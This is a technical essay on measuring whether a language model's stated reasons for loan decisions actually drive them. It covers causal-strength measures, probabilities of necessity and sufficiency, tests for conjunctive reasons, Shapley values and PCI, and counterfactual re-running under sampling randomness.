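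Cheng and colleagues describe independence as a working hypothesis that people keep until they see evidence against it. *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) extends the theory to causes that act in combination, which matters for reasons joined by "and". A bank that finds unequal powers should report them separately, since no single number describes how strongly its model responds to a low income.

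### Necessity and sufficiency

The measures so far compare rates over many runs. An applicant who has already been turned down is more likely to ask about one decision: would the bank have said yes if the income had been adequate? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for questions of this kind:

- **Probability of necessity (PN).** Given that the fact and the answer both occurred, the probability that the answer would have been absent without the fact.
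- **Probability of sufficiency (PS).** Given that the fact and the answer were both absent, the probability that adding the fact would have produced the answer.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).** The probability that the answer would occur with the fact and would not occur without it.

The bank cannot observe any of these directly, because the income in a single run is either low or adequate, but it can work out limits on them. Suppose that every run would have had a definite answer under either income. (A later section discusses what this means for a model that chooses its words partly at random.) There are then four kinds of run: the model rejects either way, only with the low income, only with the adequate income, or not at all.

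With a short credit history, the model rejects in 95 runs out of 100 when the income is low and in 90 when it is adequate. Runs in which only the low income leads to rejection must therefore outnumber runs in which only the adequate income does, by exactly 5. There can't be more than 10 of them, because the model approves only 10 applications when the income is adequate. So PNS is between 0.05 and 0.10. When a tester sets the cited fact, the general result is

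max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Dividing both limits by p₁ gives the limits on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the limits on PS.

| Change to the application | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised, history short | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Income raised, history long | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Both faults removed | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.94 to 1 |

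The bank can therefore tell the original applicant that an adequate income alone would probably not have helped, since PN is at most 0.11. It can be much less certain about sufficiency, because if the model approves an applicant with an adequate income and a short history, the chance that a low income would have led it to reject them could be anything from 50% to 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are as narrow as possible without further assumptions.

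One further assumption reduces each range to a single number. *Monotonicity* means that adding the cited fact never turns a rejection into an approval, so there are no runs in which only the adequate income leads to rejection. All three quantities then take their lowest possible values:

PNS = p₁ − p₀

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The last formula is Cheng's, so the probability of sufficiency equals causal power if there is no confounding (the fact's presence is unrelated to how the model would respond) and the fact never prevents the answer. These conditions don't require the low income and the short history to act independently. So although the loan model violates Cheng's assumptions, 0.5 and 0.89 are still the probabilities that a low income would be enough for rejection in two different kinds of application.

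Monotonicity could easily fail for a language model. A low income might sometimes lead the model to look harder for strengths in an application, and so to approve an applicant it would otherwise have rejected. If low income lowered the overall rejection rate, that would prove that monotonicity had failed, but a higher rejection rate does not prove that it holds. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives precise estimates from monotonicity or an alternative independence assumption, and warns that both may fail in practice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) is more cautious and uses whatever is known about the causal structure to narrow the limits. Unless the bank has a good argument for monotonicity, it should report the range.

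Without confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/(p₁/p₀), where p₁/p₀ is Lewis's ratio. A ratio above 2 therefore means that the effect would more likely than not have been absent without the cause. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required such a ratio before holding someone responsible for a harm. They call this conservative because PN can exceed 0.5 even when the ratio is below 2.

### The case for the probability difference

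Sprenger argues that the probability difference is the best measure of causal strength, or how much difference a cause makes. He starts from the weak requirement that causal strength should depend only on p₁ and the probability under a contrast, never falling when p₁ rises and never rising when the contrasting probability does. He then proves that certain further conditions narrow the choice to one measure, or to one family of measures that rank causes in the same order.

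| Further condition | What remains |
|---|---|
| Adding another possible outcome to the effect increases strength if the cause makes that outcome more likely, decreases it if less likely, and otherwise leaves it alone | Probability difference |
| In a chain with a single path, the strength of the whole is the product of the strengths of the links | Probability difference |
| Joining an unrelated outcome to the effect with "and" leaves strength unchanged | Lewis's ratio |
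| The previous condition holds for causes that prevent an effect, and preventing something ranks like causing its absence | Causal power, with a separate formula for prevention |
| A cause that is equally strong for two independent effects is equally strong for both together | log p₁ / log p₀ |
| Outcomes that are equivalent once the cause is present get the same strength | Conditional probability |

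The first result also allows Suppes's measure if the contrast is the overall rate instead of the absence of the cause, and the last result uses that contrast.

To see why the first condition is attractive, suppose a loan model can reject an application, approve it or refer it to a human. A low income raises the probability of rejection from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the probability of referral at 0.3. If the bank instead measures the effect of low income on *not getting an immediate approval*, the outcome also includes referrals, which income does not affect. The probability difference is still 0.3, but causal power rises from 0.38 to 0.60, because runs that end in referral no longer count as opportunities for low income to produce the outcome.

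The second condition is useful for tests of a model's written reasoning. Suppose a low income raises the probability that the model writes "unaffordable" from 0.2 to 0.8, and writing this word raises the probability of rejection from 0.4 to 0.9. If income affects the decision only through that word, the rejection rate is 0.80 with a low income and 0.50 without one. The difference of 0.30 is the product of the differences for the two steps, 0.6 and 0.5. Causal powers don't multiply this way. They are 0.75 and 0.83 for the two steps, which gives a product of 0.63, but the causal power for the whole chain is 0.60. Sprenger admits that other rules for chains would also make sense, and prefers multiplication partly because it is simple.

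Sprenger's remaining argument is mainly against Lewis's ratio. Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there and has no effect on whether FC Barcelona wins its next match. The rain should therefore be a weaker cause of *high umbrella sales and a Barcelona win* than of high umbrella sales, but the ratio is the same for both. Sprenger warns that doctors who relied on ratios could think a painkiller also lowers cholesterol, because its ratio for both effects together would equal its ratio for relieving pain.

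Sprenger counts this against causal power too, because the formula for prevention has the same defect. For causes that produce an effect, though, causal power gives sensible results for "and" but odd ones for "or". Suppose the history is long, the cause is the low income, and the effect is that the model rejects the application *and* a fair coin lands heads. The two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, so causal power falls from 0.89 to 0.42, while Lewis's ratio stays at 9. If the effect is instead that the model rejects the application *or* the coin lands heads, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, and causal power is still 0.89.

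A defender of causal power could accept this result. When the coin lands heads, the effect occurs whatever the income is, so only the other runs show what a low income can do, and nothing has changed in those runs. The disagreement is about whether a measure should count all runs or only those in which the cause could have made a difference.

### The case for causal power

Cheng and colleagues argue that the probability difference cannot describe a cause that acts independently of other causes. They imagine two trials of a headache medicine. In the first, everyone in the untreated group has a headache, and half of the treated group does. In the second, half of the untreated group has a headache, and nobody in the treated group does. The probability difference is −0.5 in both trials, which suggests that the medicine was equally effective in each. But it relieved half of the headaches in the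 first trial and all of them in the second. The probability difference stayed the same only because the medicine worked twice as well when fewer patients had headaches.

Students who saw data of this kind gave answers that matched causal power. They estimated that the medicine would relieve about 50 of 100 people with headaches in the first case and all 100 in the second. How people judge causes matters for how the bank should explain its results, though it doesn't settle which measure is correct. If an applicant hears "because the income is low" as a claim about how strongly the model responds to low incomes, a small probability difference may not be what they have in mind.

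In the loan example, too, the effects of the two faults on the rejection rate can't simply add up, because the original application would then have a rejection probability of 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.80, or 1.70. If a strict model rejects 90% of applicants anyway, income can raise the rejection probability by at most 0.10, however strongly the model responds to it. A bank comparing a strict model with a lenient one therefore can't conclude from a smaller difference that the strict model gives income less weight.

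van Rooij and Schulz reach causal power by a different route, in trying to say when a sentence of the form "if A, then C" is acceptable. Requiring only that A make C more likely is too weak, because a conditional should also make its second half probable. The philosopher Igor Douven therefore proposed two requirements: C is more likely with A than without it, and C is highly likely given A. van Rooij and Schulz suggest that the two together amount to requiring a high causal power. This is only roughly true. In the original application, rejection is highly likely given the low income and slightly more likely than without it, yet the causal power is only 0.5. Here causal power seems the better guide, since "if the income is low, the model rejects" would mislead an applicant whose credit history leads to rejection nine times out of ten anyway.

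Some conditionals are acceptable even though the condition seems to make no difference to the outcome. Someone might say that if Mary leaves early, Bill will be unhappy, and add that if she stays, he will *still* be unhappy. Van Rooij and Schulz explain this by making causal power relative to background conditions. Mary's leaving early would normally matter to Bill, and the word "still" indicates that the normal conditions do not hold. Similarly, a model's stated reason, such as "because the income is low", might be a good account of how it treats applicants with an ordinary credit history, even if income barely matters for this applicant. Testing the reason only on the original application would miss this.

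### Which measure to use

The table matches measures to questions the bank might ask about low income. The ranges are Tian and Pearl's limits. If monotonicity holds, the lower end of each range is the exact value.

| Question | Measure | History short | History long |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model reject when the income is low? | Conditional probability | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| How much does the low income add to the rejection rate? | Probability difference | 0.05 | 0.80 |
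| The model rejected an applicant with a low income. Would it have approved them with an adequate one? | Probability of necessity | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.89 to 1 |
| The model approved an applicant with an adequate income. Would a low income have led to rejection? | Probability of sufficiency | 0.50 to 1 | 0.89 to 1 |

The probability of necessity is the closest match for a reason that a model gives after a particular decision, because it expresses the but-for test as a probability. The probability difference is better for estimating how many decisions would change if the bank altered its applications or its instructions to the model. Causal power is better for comparing models, or groups of applicants, whose rejection rates differ for unrelated reasons.

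Sprenger recommends the probability difference as the default, which seems right for a headline result, mainly because it requires the fewest assumptions. But a difference of 0.05 could be a change from 0.90 to 0.95, where the causal power is 0.5, or from 0.10 to 0.15, where it is 0.06. A tester should therefore always publish p₁ and p₀ too, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

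### Choosing the background cases

Each of these numbers depends on what else is in the application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains why philosophers compare cases in which the other causes are the same. Suppose smokers exercise more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers could then have less heart disease overall, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. But the comparison should not hold fixed anything the cause brings about. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, it will appear harmless among people with equal amounts of tar. For the same reason, a bank that wants to measure the full effect of income must let the model write new reasoning after each edit instead of reusing the old text.

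Similarly, one event can make a second more likely, and the second can make a third more likely, even though the first makes the third less likely. In an example that van Rooij and Schulz take from the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, smoking makes heart attacks more likely, and heart attacks make later heart pains more likely. Of the 110 people who had a heart attack, 79 get heart pains, compared with 40 of the 90 who did not. Yet only 45 of 100 smokers get heart pains, compared with 74 of 100 non-smokers, because smoking also affects the pains by another path. So if a bank shows that income affects the model's reasoning and that the reasoning affects the decision, it has not yet shown that income raises the rejection rate.

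A test cannot show the effect of a fact that is the same in every case. Cheng gives the example of a forest fire. People call a dropped cigarette the cause and oxygen a condition that made the fire possible, because they are comparing forests, all of which contain oxygen. If the fire were in a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, they might well call oxygen the cause. Similarly, if every prompt instructs the loan model to be cautious, that instruction may be responsible for many rejections, but the bank will discover this only if it also tests prompts without the instruction.

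When the bank averages over many applications, the result also depends on the mix of applicants. If 80% of them have short credit histories, the average probability difference for low income is 0.20. If only 20% do, it is 0.65. Causal power changes less, from 0.77 to 0.88, when the bank calculates it from the average rejection rates. Van Rooij and Schulz instead calculate causal power separately for each background and then average the results, which gives 0.58 when 80% have short histories. The results differ because causal power calculated from average rates depends mostly on applicants whom the model would approve if their incomes were adequate, and most of those have long credit histories. A tester who reports an average causal power needs to say how they calculated it.

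The average effect over everyone can also differ greatly from the effect among the people who received a particular decision. Tian and Pearl imagine a patient who dies after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment that assigns patients to take the drug or not, 16 in 1,000 die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. Assuming monotonicity, these figures alone would put the probability of necessity at 0.125. But among 2,000 patients who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 users died and 28 of the 1,000 non-users did. According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the non-users already account for all 28. So both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. The bank can avoid this problem by editing the applications in which the model cited a low income, instead of estimating the effect from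 a random sample of applicants.

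## Testing reasons joined by "and" or "or"

The loan model's explanation, "because the income is low (A) and the credit history is short (B)", is a conjunctive reason, meaning a stated reason whose parts are joined by "and". A bank can't always infer the score of the whole reason from the scores of its parts, or the reverse. The examples below use the probability difference and assume that the bank tests many applications. Half of the applications have a low income and, independently, half have a short credit history, so the four combinations are equally common.

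### From the parts to the whole

Suppose a loan model has learned that people with both a low income and a short credit history are usually students, and that students repay their loans. It rejects 10% of applicants with neither trait, 90% of those with only one, and 20% of those with both.

Across all applications, the rejection rate is 0.55 when the income is low (the average of 0.2 and 0.9) and 0.50 when it is adequate. The low income therefore has a probability difference of +0.05, and so does the short credit history. But the model rejects 20% of applicants with both faults and 63% of everyone else, so "A and B" has a difference of −0.43. The combination makes rejection less likely even though each part makes it more likely. The pattern is reversed for approval, since each fault lowers its probability by 0.05 while the combination raises it by 0.43.

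Testing each reason separately can also mislead when the reasons are joined by "or". Suppose a model rejects 90% of applicants with both fault A and fault B, 10% of those with exactly one, and 50% of those with neither. Each fault has a difference of +0.20, but the average rejection rate for applicants with at least one fault is 37%, so "A or B" has a difference of −0.13.

An answer can also have several parts. Suppose a model can reject an application, recommend debt advice, or do both.

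| What the model does | Adequate income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the application | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Recommends debt advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Does at least one | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

When the income is adequate, this model always gives both a rejection and debt advice, or neither. When the income is low, it always gives at least one, but usually only one. So the low income makes rejection more likely and debt advice more likely, but makes the two together less likely.

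Probability differences add up over outcomes that exclude each other, which is the property behind Sprenger's first argument for this measure. If two outcomes overlap, the difference for "at least one" is the sum of their differences minus the difference for "both", which in the table is 0.1 + 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The differences for "both" and "at least one" therefore always have the same total as the differences for the two parts. So a reason that raises the probability of each part must also raise the probability of "both" or "at least one", though not necessarily the one the bank cares about.

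### Idle conjuncts

An idle conjunct is a part of a reason joined by "and" that has no effect on the answer. For example, the model from the first section ignores credit history but still adds "and the credit history is short" to its explanations. Suppose it rejects 90% of applicants with low incomes and 10% of the others. Applicants with both a low income and a short credit history then have a rejection rate of 0.90, and everyone else averages 0.37. The whole reason has a difference of +0.53, even though the part about credit history is irrelevant.

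Adding more irrelevant facts lowers the difference surprisingly little. With two irrelevant facts it is 0.46, and however many the model adds, it stays above 0.40, half the difference for low income alone. Facts that are true of almost everyone lower it even less. If 95% of applicants have the irrelevant feature, the difference for the whole reason is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for low income alone. A model could therefore pad its explanations with true but irrelevant statements and still do well on a test of the whole reason.

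The same thing happens with "or". In this model, "the income is low or the credit history is short" also has a difference of +0.53. The minimality condition in Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes parts of an "and" reason that make no difference, but a tester can apply it only by testing the parts.

### What "not (A and B)" means

The differences of −0.43 and +0.53 both come from comparing applicants who have both faults with everyone else. That second group, "not (A and B)", includes applicants with only the first fault, only the second, or neither. A bank testing one application therefore has to decide whether to remove both faults, only the first or only the second. The table gives the fall in the probability of rejection for each choice, starting from an application with both faults.

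| Loan model | Both removed | Only low income removed | Only short history removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 90% with both faults, otherwise 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Original example | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Ignores credit history | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Recognises students | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.43 |

Removing both faults gives almost the same result for the first three models, although one needs both faults, one needs either, and one needs only the low income. For the model that recognises students, even the sign of the result depends on which faults are removed.

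The average in the last column is the least useful of these numbers because it depends on the mix of applicants. If nine in ten of the applicants who lack the combination had neither fault, the average for the original example would be 0.77 instead of 0.32.

On Lewis's account, we should compare the original case with the closest situation in which "A and B" is false. Removing one fault is a smaller change than removing two, so the bank should remove only one. If neither single change is smaller than the other, the but-for claim is true only if each change alone turns the rejection into an approval. In the original example neither does, so the reason "A and B" fails this test, although it passes when the bank removes both faults.

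Programs that explain ordinary classifiers start with a different answer and look for the smallest changes to the input that would produce it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares two ways of reporting these changes. A *closest-world* explanation lists every smallest change, joined by "or". A *conjunctive* explanation gives one set of changes, joined by "and", plus the facts that must stay the same to guarantee the new answer.

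Their worked example uses abstract variables, but it could describe a bank that approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and a long credit history. The bank rejects an applicant who has a steady job, a short credit history and no guarantor. The closest-world explanation is that the bank would have approved the application with a long history or a guarantor. There are two conjunctive explanations:

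- A long history would be enough as long as the applicant keeps the steady job, with or without a guarantor.
- A guarantor would be enough whatever the job and the history.

The closest-world explanation is shorter, but it leaves out that the first route depends on the job. It also takes much more computation. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions by classifiers built from decision trees. Listing all the smallest changes took more than five minutes in 428 cases, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. Finding one conjunctive explanation took about two seconds on average and always finished within the time limit.

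In tests on small neural networks, the median conjunctive explanation changed one feature but required 17 others to stay the same. So if changing the income alters the answer for one application, it may not do so for a slightly different one. Like Darwiche and Hirth's method, the programs don't work on language models.

### Which inferences are valid

Some logicians have worked out which inferences are valid for yes-or-no claims about difference-making. Rott (2019), in *Difference-Making Conditionals and the Relevant Ramsey Test*, proposes that a person should accept "if A, then C" when they would believe C on supposing that A is true, but not on supposing that A is false. The second requirement makes A relevant to C.

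*Inductive Reasoning with Difference-making Conditionals* (Sezgin, Kern-Isberner and Rott, 2020) shows that a claim that one thing made the difference to another is equivalent to a pair of simpler claims. Suppose the weather turns cold and a pipe breaks in an old farmhouse. Saying that the cold made the difference means that if it is cold, the pipe will break, and if it is not cold, the pipe *might* not break. Rott also studies a stricter version that replaces "might not" with "will not". The two versions resemble McHugh's wide and narrow definitions.

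In this logic, a reason that makes a difference to one outcome doesn't always make a difference to a broader outcome that includes it. Suppose a model rejects every applicant with a low income and refers everyone else to a human. Low income makes a difference to whether the model rejects the application, but not to whether it *rejects the application or refers it*, because it always does one or the other. Sezgin and colleagues report that Rott calls the failure of the inference from the narrower outcome to the broader one the hallmark of difference-making conditionals. A bank that has shown that income affects rejections therefore can't conclude that it affects a broader category, such as "not approved immediately", without testing that too.

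Rott (2023), in *Difference-Making Conditionals and Connexivity*, notes that "if A, then A or B" looks trivial but is not always acceptable. If the applicant would have a short credit history whatever their income, a low income makes no difference to whether they have at least one of the two faults. "If A and B, then A" can fail for a similar reason.

The table compares Rott's conditionals with the probability difference. In the last column, "makes a difference to" means "raises the probability of".

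| Principle | Rott's conditionals | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| If A makes a difference to X and to Y, it makes a difference to "X and Y" | Holds | Fails |
| If A makes a difference to "X and Y", it makes a difference to X or to Y | Holds | Fails |
| If A makes a difference to X, it makes a difference to "X or Y" | Fails | Fails |
| If A and B each make a difference to X, so does "A or B" | Fails | Fails |
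| A and the absence of A cannot both make a difference to X | Holds | Holds |

The first principle holds for Rott because anyone who believes X and Y separately should also believe "X and Y". Probabilities do not work this way, as the debt advice example showed. Recording only whether each outcome is more likely than not doesn't fix this, because when the income is low, rejection and debt advice each have a probability of 0.6, but the probability of both together is only 0.2. So the principle is reliable only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

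Rott traces the last principle to Aristotle. The bank can use it to check a model's explanations. If the model rejects an applicant "because the income is low", and then rejects the same applicant with a higher income "because the income is adequate", at least one of the explanations is wrong.

Rott's logic also shows when two reasons support their conjunction. Suppose both faults are present, the answer is fixed for each input, and removing either fault alone turns the rejection into an approval. The combined reason then passes the but-for test on Lewis's reading, because the closest situation without the combination is one where only one fault has been removed. The inference from the separate reasons to the combined one can fail when the faults are absent. If the model that recognises students always gave its more likely answer, adding either fault alone to a faultless application would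 cause a rejection, but adding both would not.

### A procedure for reasons with several parts

Since no single comparison is enough, a tester should run three kinds of test on a conjunctive reason:

1. Remove each part by itself, leaving the others in place.
2. Remove all the parts together.
3. Remove each part after removing all the others.

For a reason with two parts, this takes the four versions of the application that the bank has already run. The number of versions grows slowly as the reason gains parts. A reason with ten parts requires 22, whereas testing every combination would require 1,024.

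The second test shows whether the reason as a whole accounts for the answer. If removing everything the model cited barely changes the answer, either the whole reason has no effect on it or something the model didn't mention is enough to produce it without the reason. The first and third tests show how each part of the reason affects the answer.

| Effect of removing the part while the others are present | Effect of removing it once the others are gone | What the part probably does |
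|---|---|---|
| Large | Little or none | It is needed, but is not enough by itself |
| Little or none | Large | It is enough by itself, but so is something else in the reason |
| Large | Large | It matters whether or not the other parts are present |
| Little or none | Little or none | It is idle |
| One direction | The opposite direction | Its effect reverses when the other parts are present |

In the original example, the second row applies to both faults, so strictly the explanation should join them with "or", as Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason does.

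The model's explanation may still be true. In everyday English, "because A and B" can mean that the two facts led to the rejection together, or "because of A, and also because of B". The explanation is wrong on the first reading and roughly right on the second. The wording doesn't show which reading applies, so the tester should report the result for both.

The procedure can miss some patterns when a reason has four or more parts. Suppose a model cites four faults and rejects any application with at least two of them. Removing one fault leaves three, which is still enough for a rejection. Removing the only fault from an application also changes nothing, because one fault was never enough. Each part seems to have no effect, yet removing all four turns the rejection into an approval. If the second test shows a large effect and the others show none, the tester should then remove the parts in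 pairs.

### Dividing the credit

The bank may want a single number for how much each part contributed, usually the Shapley value. To calculate it, the tester adds the parts one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages each part's changes over every possible order.

In the original example, an application with neither fault has a rejection probability of 0.10. Adding the low income raises it by 0.80 to 0.90, and then adding the short history raises it by 0.05 to 0.95. If the faults are added in the other order, the two increases swap. Each fault's average increase is therefore 0.425, and the two averages add up to 0.85, the effect of removing both faults.

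Shapley values always add up to the total in this way, and an idle conjunct always gets zero. But they don't show whether the reasons are joined by "and" or "or". The last column of the table therefore gives the *interaction*, which is the effect of the low income when the history is short minus its effect when the history is long.

| Loan model | Low income | Short history | Total | Interaction |
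|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 90% with both faults, otherwise 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| Original example | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| Ignores credit history | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Recognises students | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

The first two models have nearly identical Shapley values, but an applicant to the first needs to fix only one fault and an applicant to the second needs to fix both. The interaction is positive when each reason has an effect only with the other, and negative when one can replace the other. For the model that recognises students, each fault changes the probability of rejection by at least 0.70 in any given application, but its Shapley value of 0.05 makes it look unimportant. A tester who reports Shapley values for a two-part reason should also report the interaction or, preferably, all four probabilities.

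### Averaging over sets of causes

Shapley values based only on inputs and answers also give two reasons equal weight in some cases where one of them never came into play. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not have helped, since a man with bad credit fails the check, and neither would changing only her credit. The pattern of answers is the same as when either of two faults is enough for rejection, so gender and credit get equal Shapley values even though the bank never checked Alice's credit.

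This is preemption, and Halpern's modified definition already handles it by holding intermediate facts at their actual values. If the bank treats it as fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check, then changing her gender gets her the loan. That definition gives only a yes or a no, however, and applying it exactly means searching through a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues propose Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), which replaces the search with an average over random samples. To score Alice's gender, a program repeats these steps many times:

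1. It draws the random numbers that settle every chance event in the model of the bank.
2. It picks a set of suspected causes that includes gender, either gender alone or gender and credit.
3. It decides at random whether to hold the result of the credit check fixed.
4. It runs the model twice with the same random numbers, once with the actual values of the suspected causes and once with different values.
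5. It counts a success if the bank rejects the application in the first run and approves it in the second.

The score is the share of successes multiplied by the probability of choosing a set that includes gender. Urbaniak and colleagues apply this score to a version of the bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men and makes occasional exceptions. For each person, the table compares the result with the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Bob is a man with bad credit whom the bank also rejected.

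| | Necessity and sufficiency | PCI, nothing held fixed | PCI, credit check sometimes held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Alice's credit | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Bob's gender | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bob's credit | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Only the last column ranks Alice's gender above her credit, the order the story supports. The method also works on larger problems. In a benchmark with a one-hour limit, an exact search for causes timed out at 17 variables, while PCI continued to at least 73. With 89 variables, PCI still identified causes correctly 85% of the time.

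PCI is less good at exposing a reason joined by "and" that made no difference. For the model that ignores credit history, the low income scores 0.53 and the credit history scores 0.27, if the three possible sets of suspects are equally likely, nothing is held fixed, and a low income never prevents a rejection. The credit history's Shapley value would be zero. Its PCI score is higher because, in the samples where the program changes both facts, the change in income alters the answer but counts toward both facts' scores.

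The bank can avoid this by allowing only sets with one member, but then two reasons that are each enough on their own to produce the answer get almost no credit. In the original example, each fault would score 0.025. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend comparing the rankings as the maximum set size increases, and relying on the simpler scores only if the rankings stay stable.

The method also requires a complete causal model, including every intermediate step and source of randomness. A bank testing a language model can change the facts in an application and run the language model again, but it has no causal model of the steps in between, so it has no obvious way to choose what to hold fixed.

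Urbaniak and colleagues prove that every cause in Halpern's sense gets a positive PCI score, provided that no suspect is a function of the others. Stated reasons can easily break this condition. For example, a model might cite a low income, a large loan and a high ratio of loan to income, but the first two determine the third, so the ratio can't change unless the income or the loan does.

Another result is that, for a single run with its random numbers fixed, the highest-scoring set is a genuine cause containing no unnecessary facts. This requires the sampler to favour smaller sets. It also requires *necessity dilution*, meaning that adding facts to a set never makes changing that set more likely to alter the answer. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that necessity dilution fails when either of two facts is enough for the answer, as in the original example.

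For such cases they offer a different rule, which is to list every set with a positive score and then discard any set that contains a smaller one on the list. The remaining sets are exactly Halpern's causes, but again only for a single run with its random numbers fixed. If the bank applied the rule to averages over many runs, each fault in the original example would have a small positive score by itself, so the rule would discard the pair that accounts for nearly all of the effect. To prevent this, the bank would have to treat scores below a chosen threshold as zero.

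## Re-running a model whose answers are random

Urbaniak and colleagues run a causal model twice with the same random numbers but different facts, so any change in the answer must come from the facts. When a bank edits an application to show a higher income and sends it to a language model again, the model normally uses new random numbers too. If the model rejects the original and approves the edited version, the cause may be the higher income or the new random numbers.

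### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A program called a sampler then uses these probabilities to draw one token at random and adds it to the text. The sampler gets its random numbers from a generator whose starting state, or seed, determines all of them (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Repeating a run with the same seed therefore gives the same text if the prompt, the settings and every step of the arithmetic are also the same.

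Temperature is the number by which a model divides its token scores before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and at zero the sampler always picks the most likely token. Suppose the loan model answers with a single token, "reject" or "approve", and the rates in the loan table are for a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so odds of 19 to 1 in favour of rejection become 361 to 1. The table gives the probability of rejection before and after the bank raises the income.

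| Temperature | History short | Fall | History long | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 to 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 to 0.988 | 0.01 | 0.988 to 0.012 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 to 0 | 1 |

A test at temperature zero misses the fall from 0.95 to 0.90 because "reject" is the more likely token both times. It detects a change only when the probability crosses 0.5, and then it exaggerates the change, making a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 look like a complete reversal. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar warning from Miller, who gives an example in which switching to temperature zero raises a model's expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. However, if the bank makes its real decisions at temperature zero, it should test at zero so that it tests the system it uses.

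Other settings can hide the effect too. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, "reject" exceeds it by itself in both versions of the application, so the model rejects both every time.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. *GYROval* reports that the lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical texts after it made the arithmetic independent of batch size.

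Many testers can't set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found no working temperature control in 33 of 205 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, the main model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. A tester should therefore run the unedited prompt repeatedly to learn how much the answers vary without any edit.

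### Keeping the random numbers fixed

The bank wants to know whether the model would have approved a particular rejected applicant if their income had been adequate and their credit history still short. The model could approve or reject either version of the application, so someone has to decide what "would have approved" means.

One approach is to suppose that the income had been different but the random draws had been the same. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) both use the *Gumbel-max* method for this. For each possible token, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes a noise value, −log(−log u), and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total, which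 selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Since all the randomness is in the noise values, the tester can change the prompt, let the model compute new probabilities, and add the old noise values to their logarithms.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step so they can recreate the noise later. In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The story diverged after a few words with new noise, but with the original noise it followed the first version for several sentences before giving Maeve a happy ending.

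Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm works even if nobody saved the random noise used to generate a text. For each token in the text, it randomly draws noise values from those that would have made the model choose that token.

Gumbel-max sampling favours answers close to the actual one because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*. The answer can switch from one token to another only if the new token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the old one's. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves that the method always has this property, and that with two possible outcomes this property implies monotonicity. Here, monotonicity means that removing the low income never causes a rejection.

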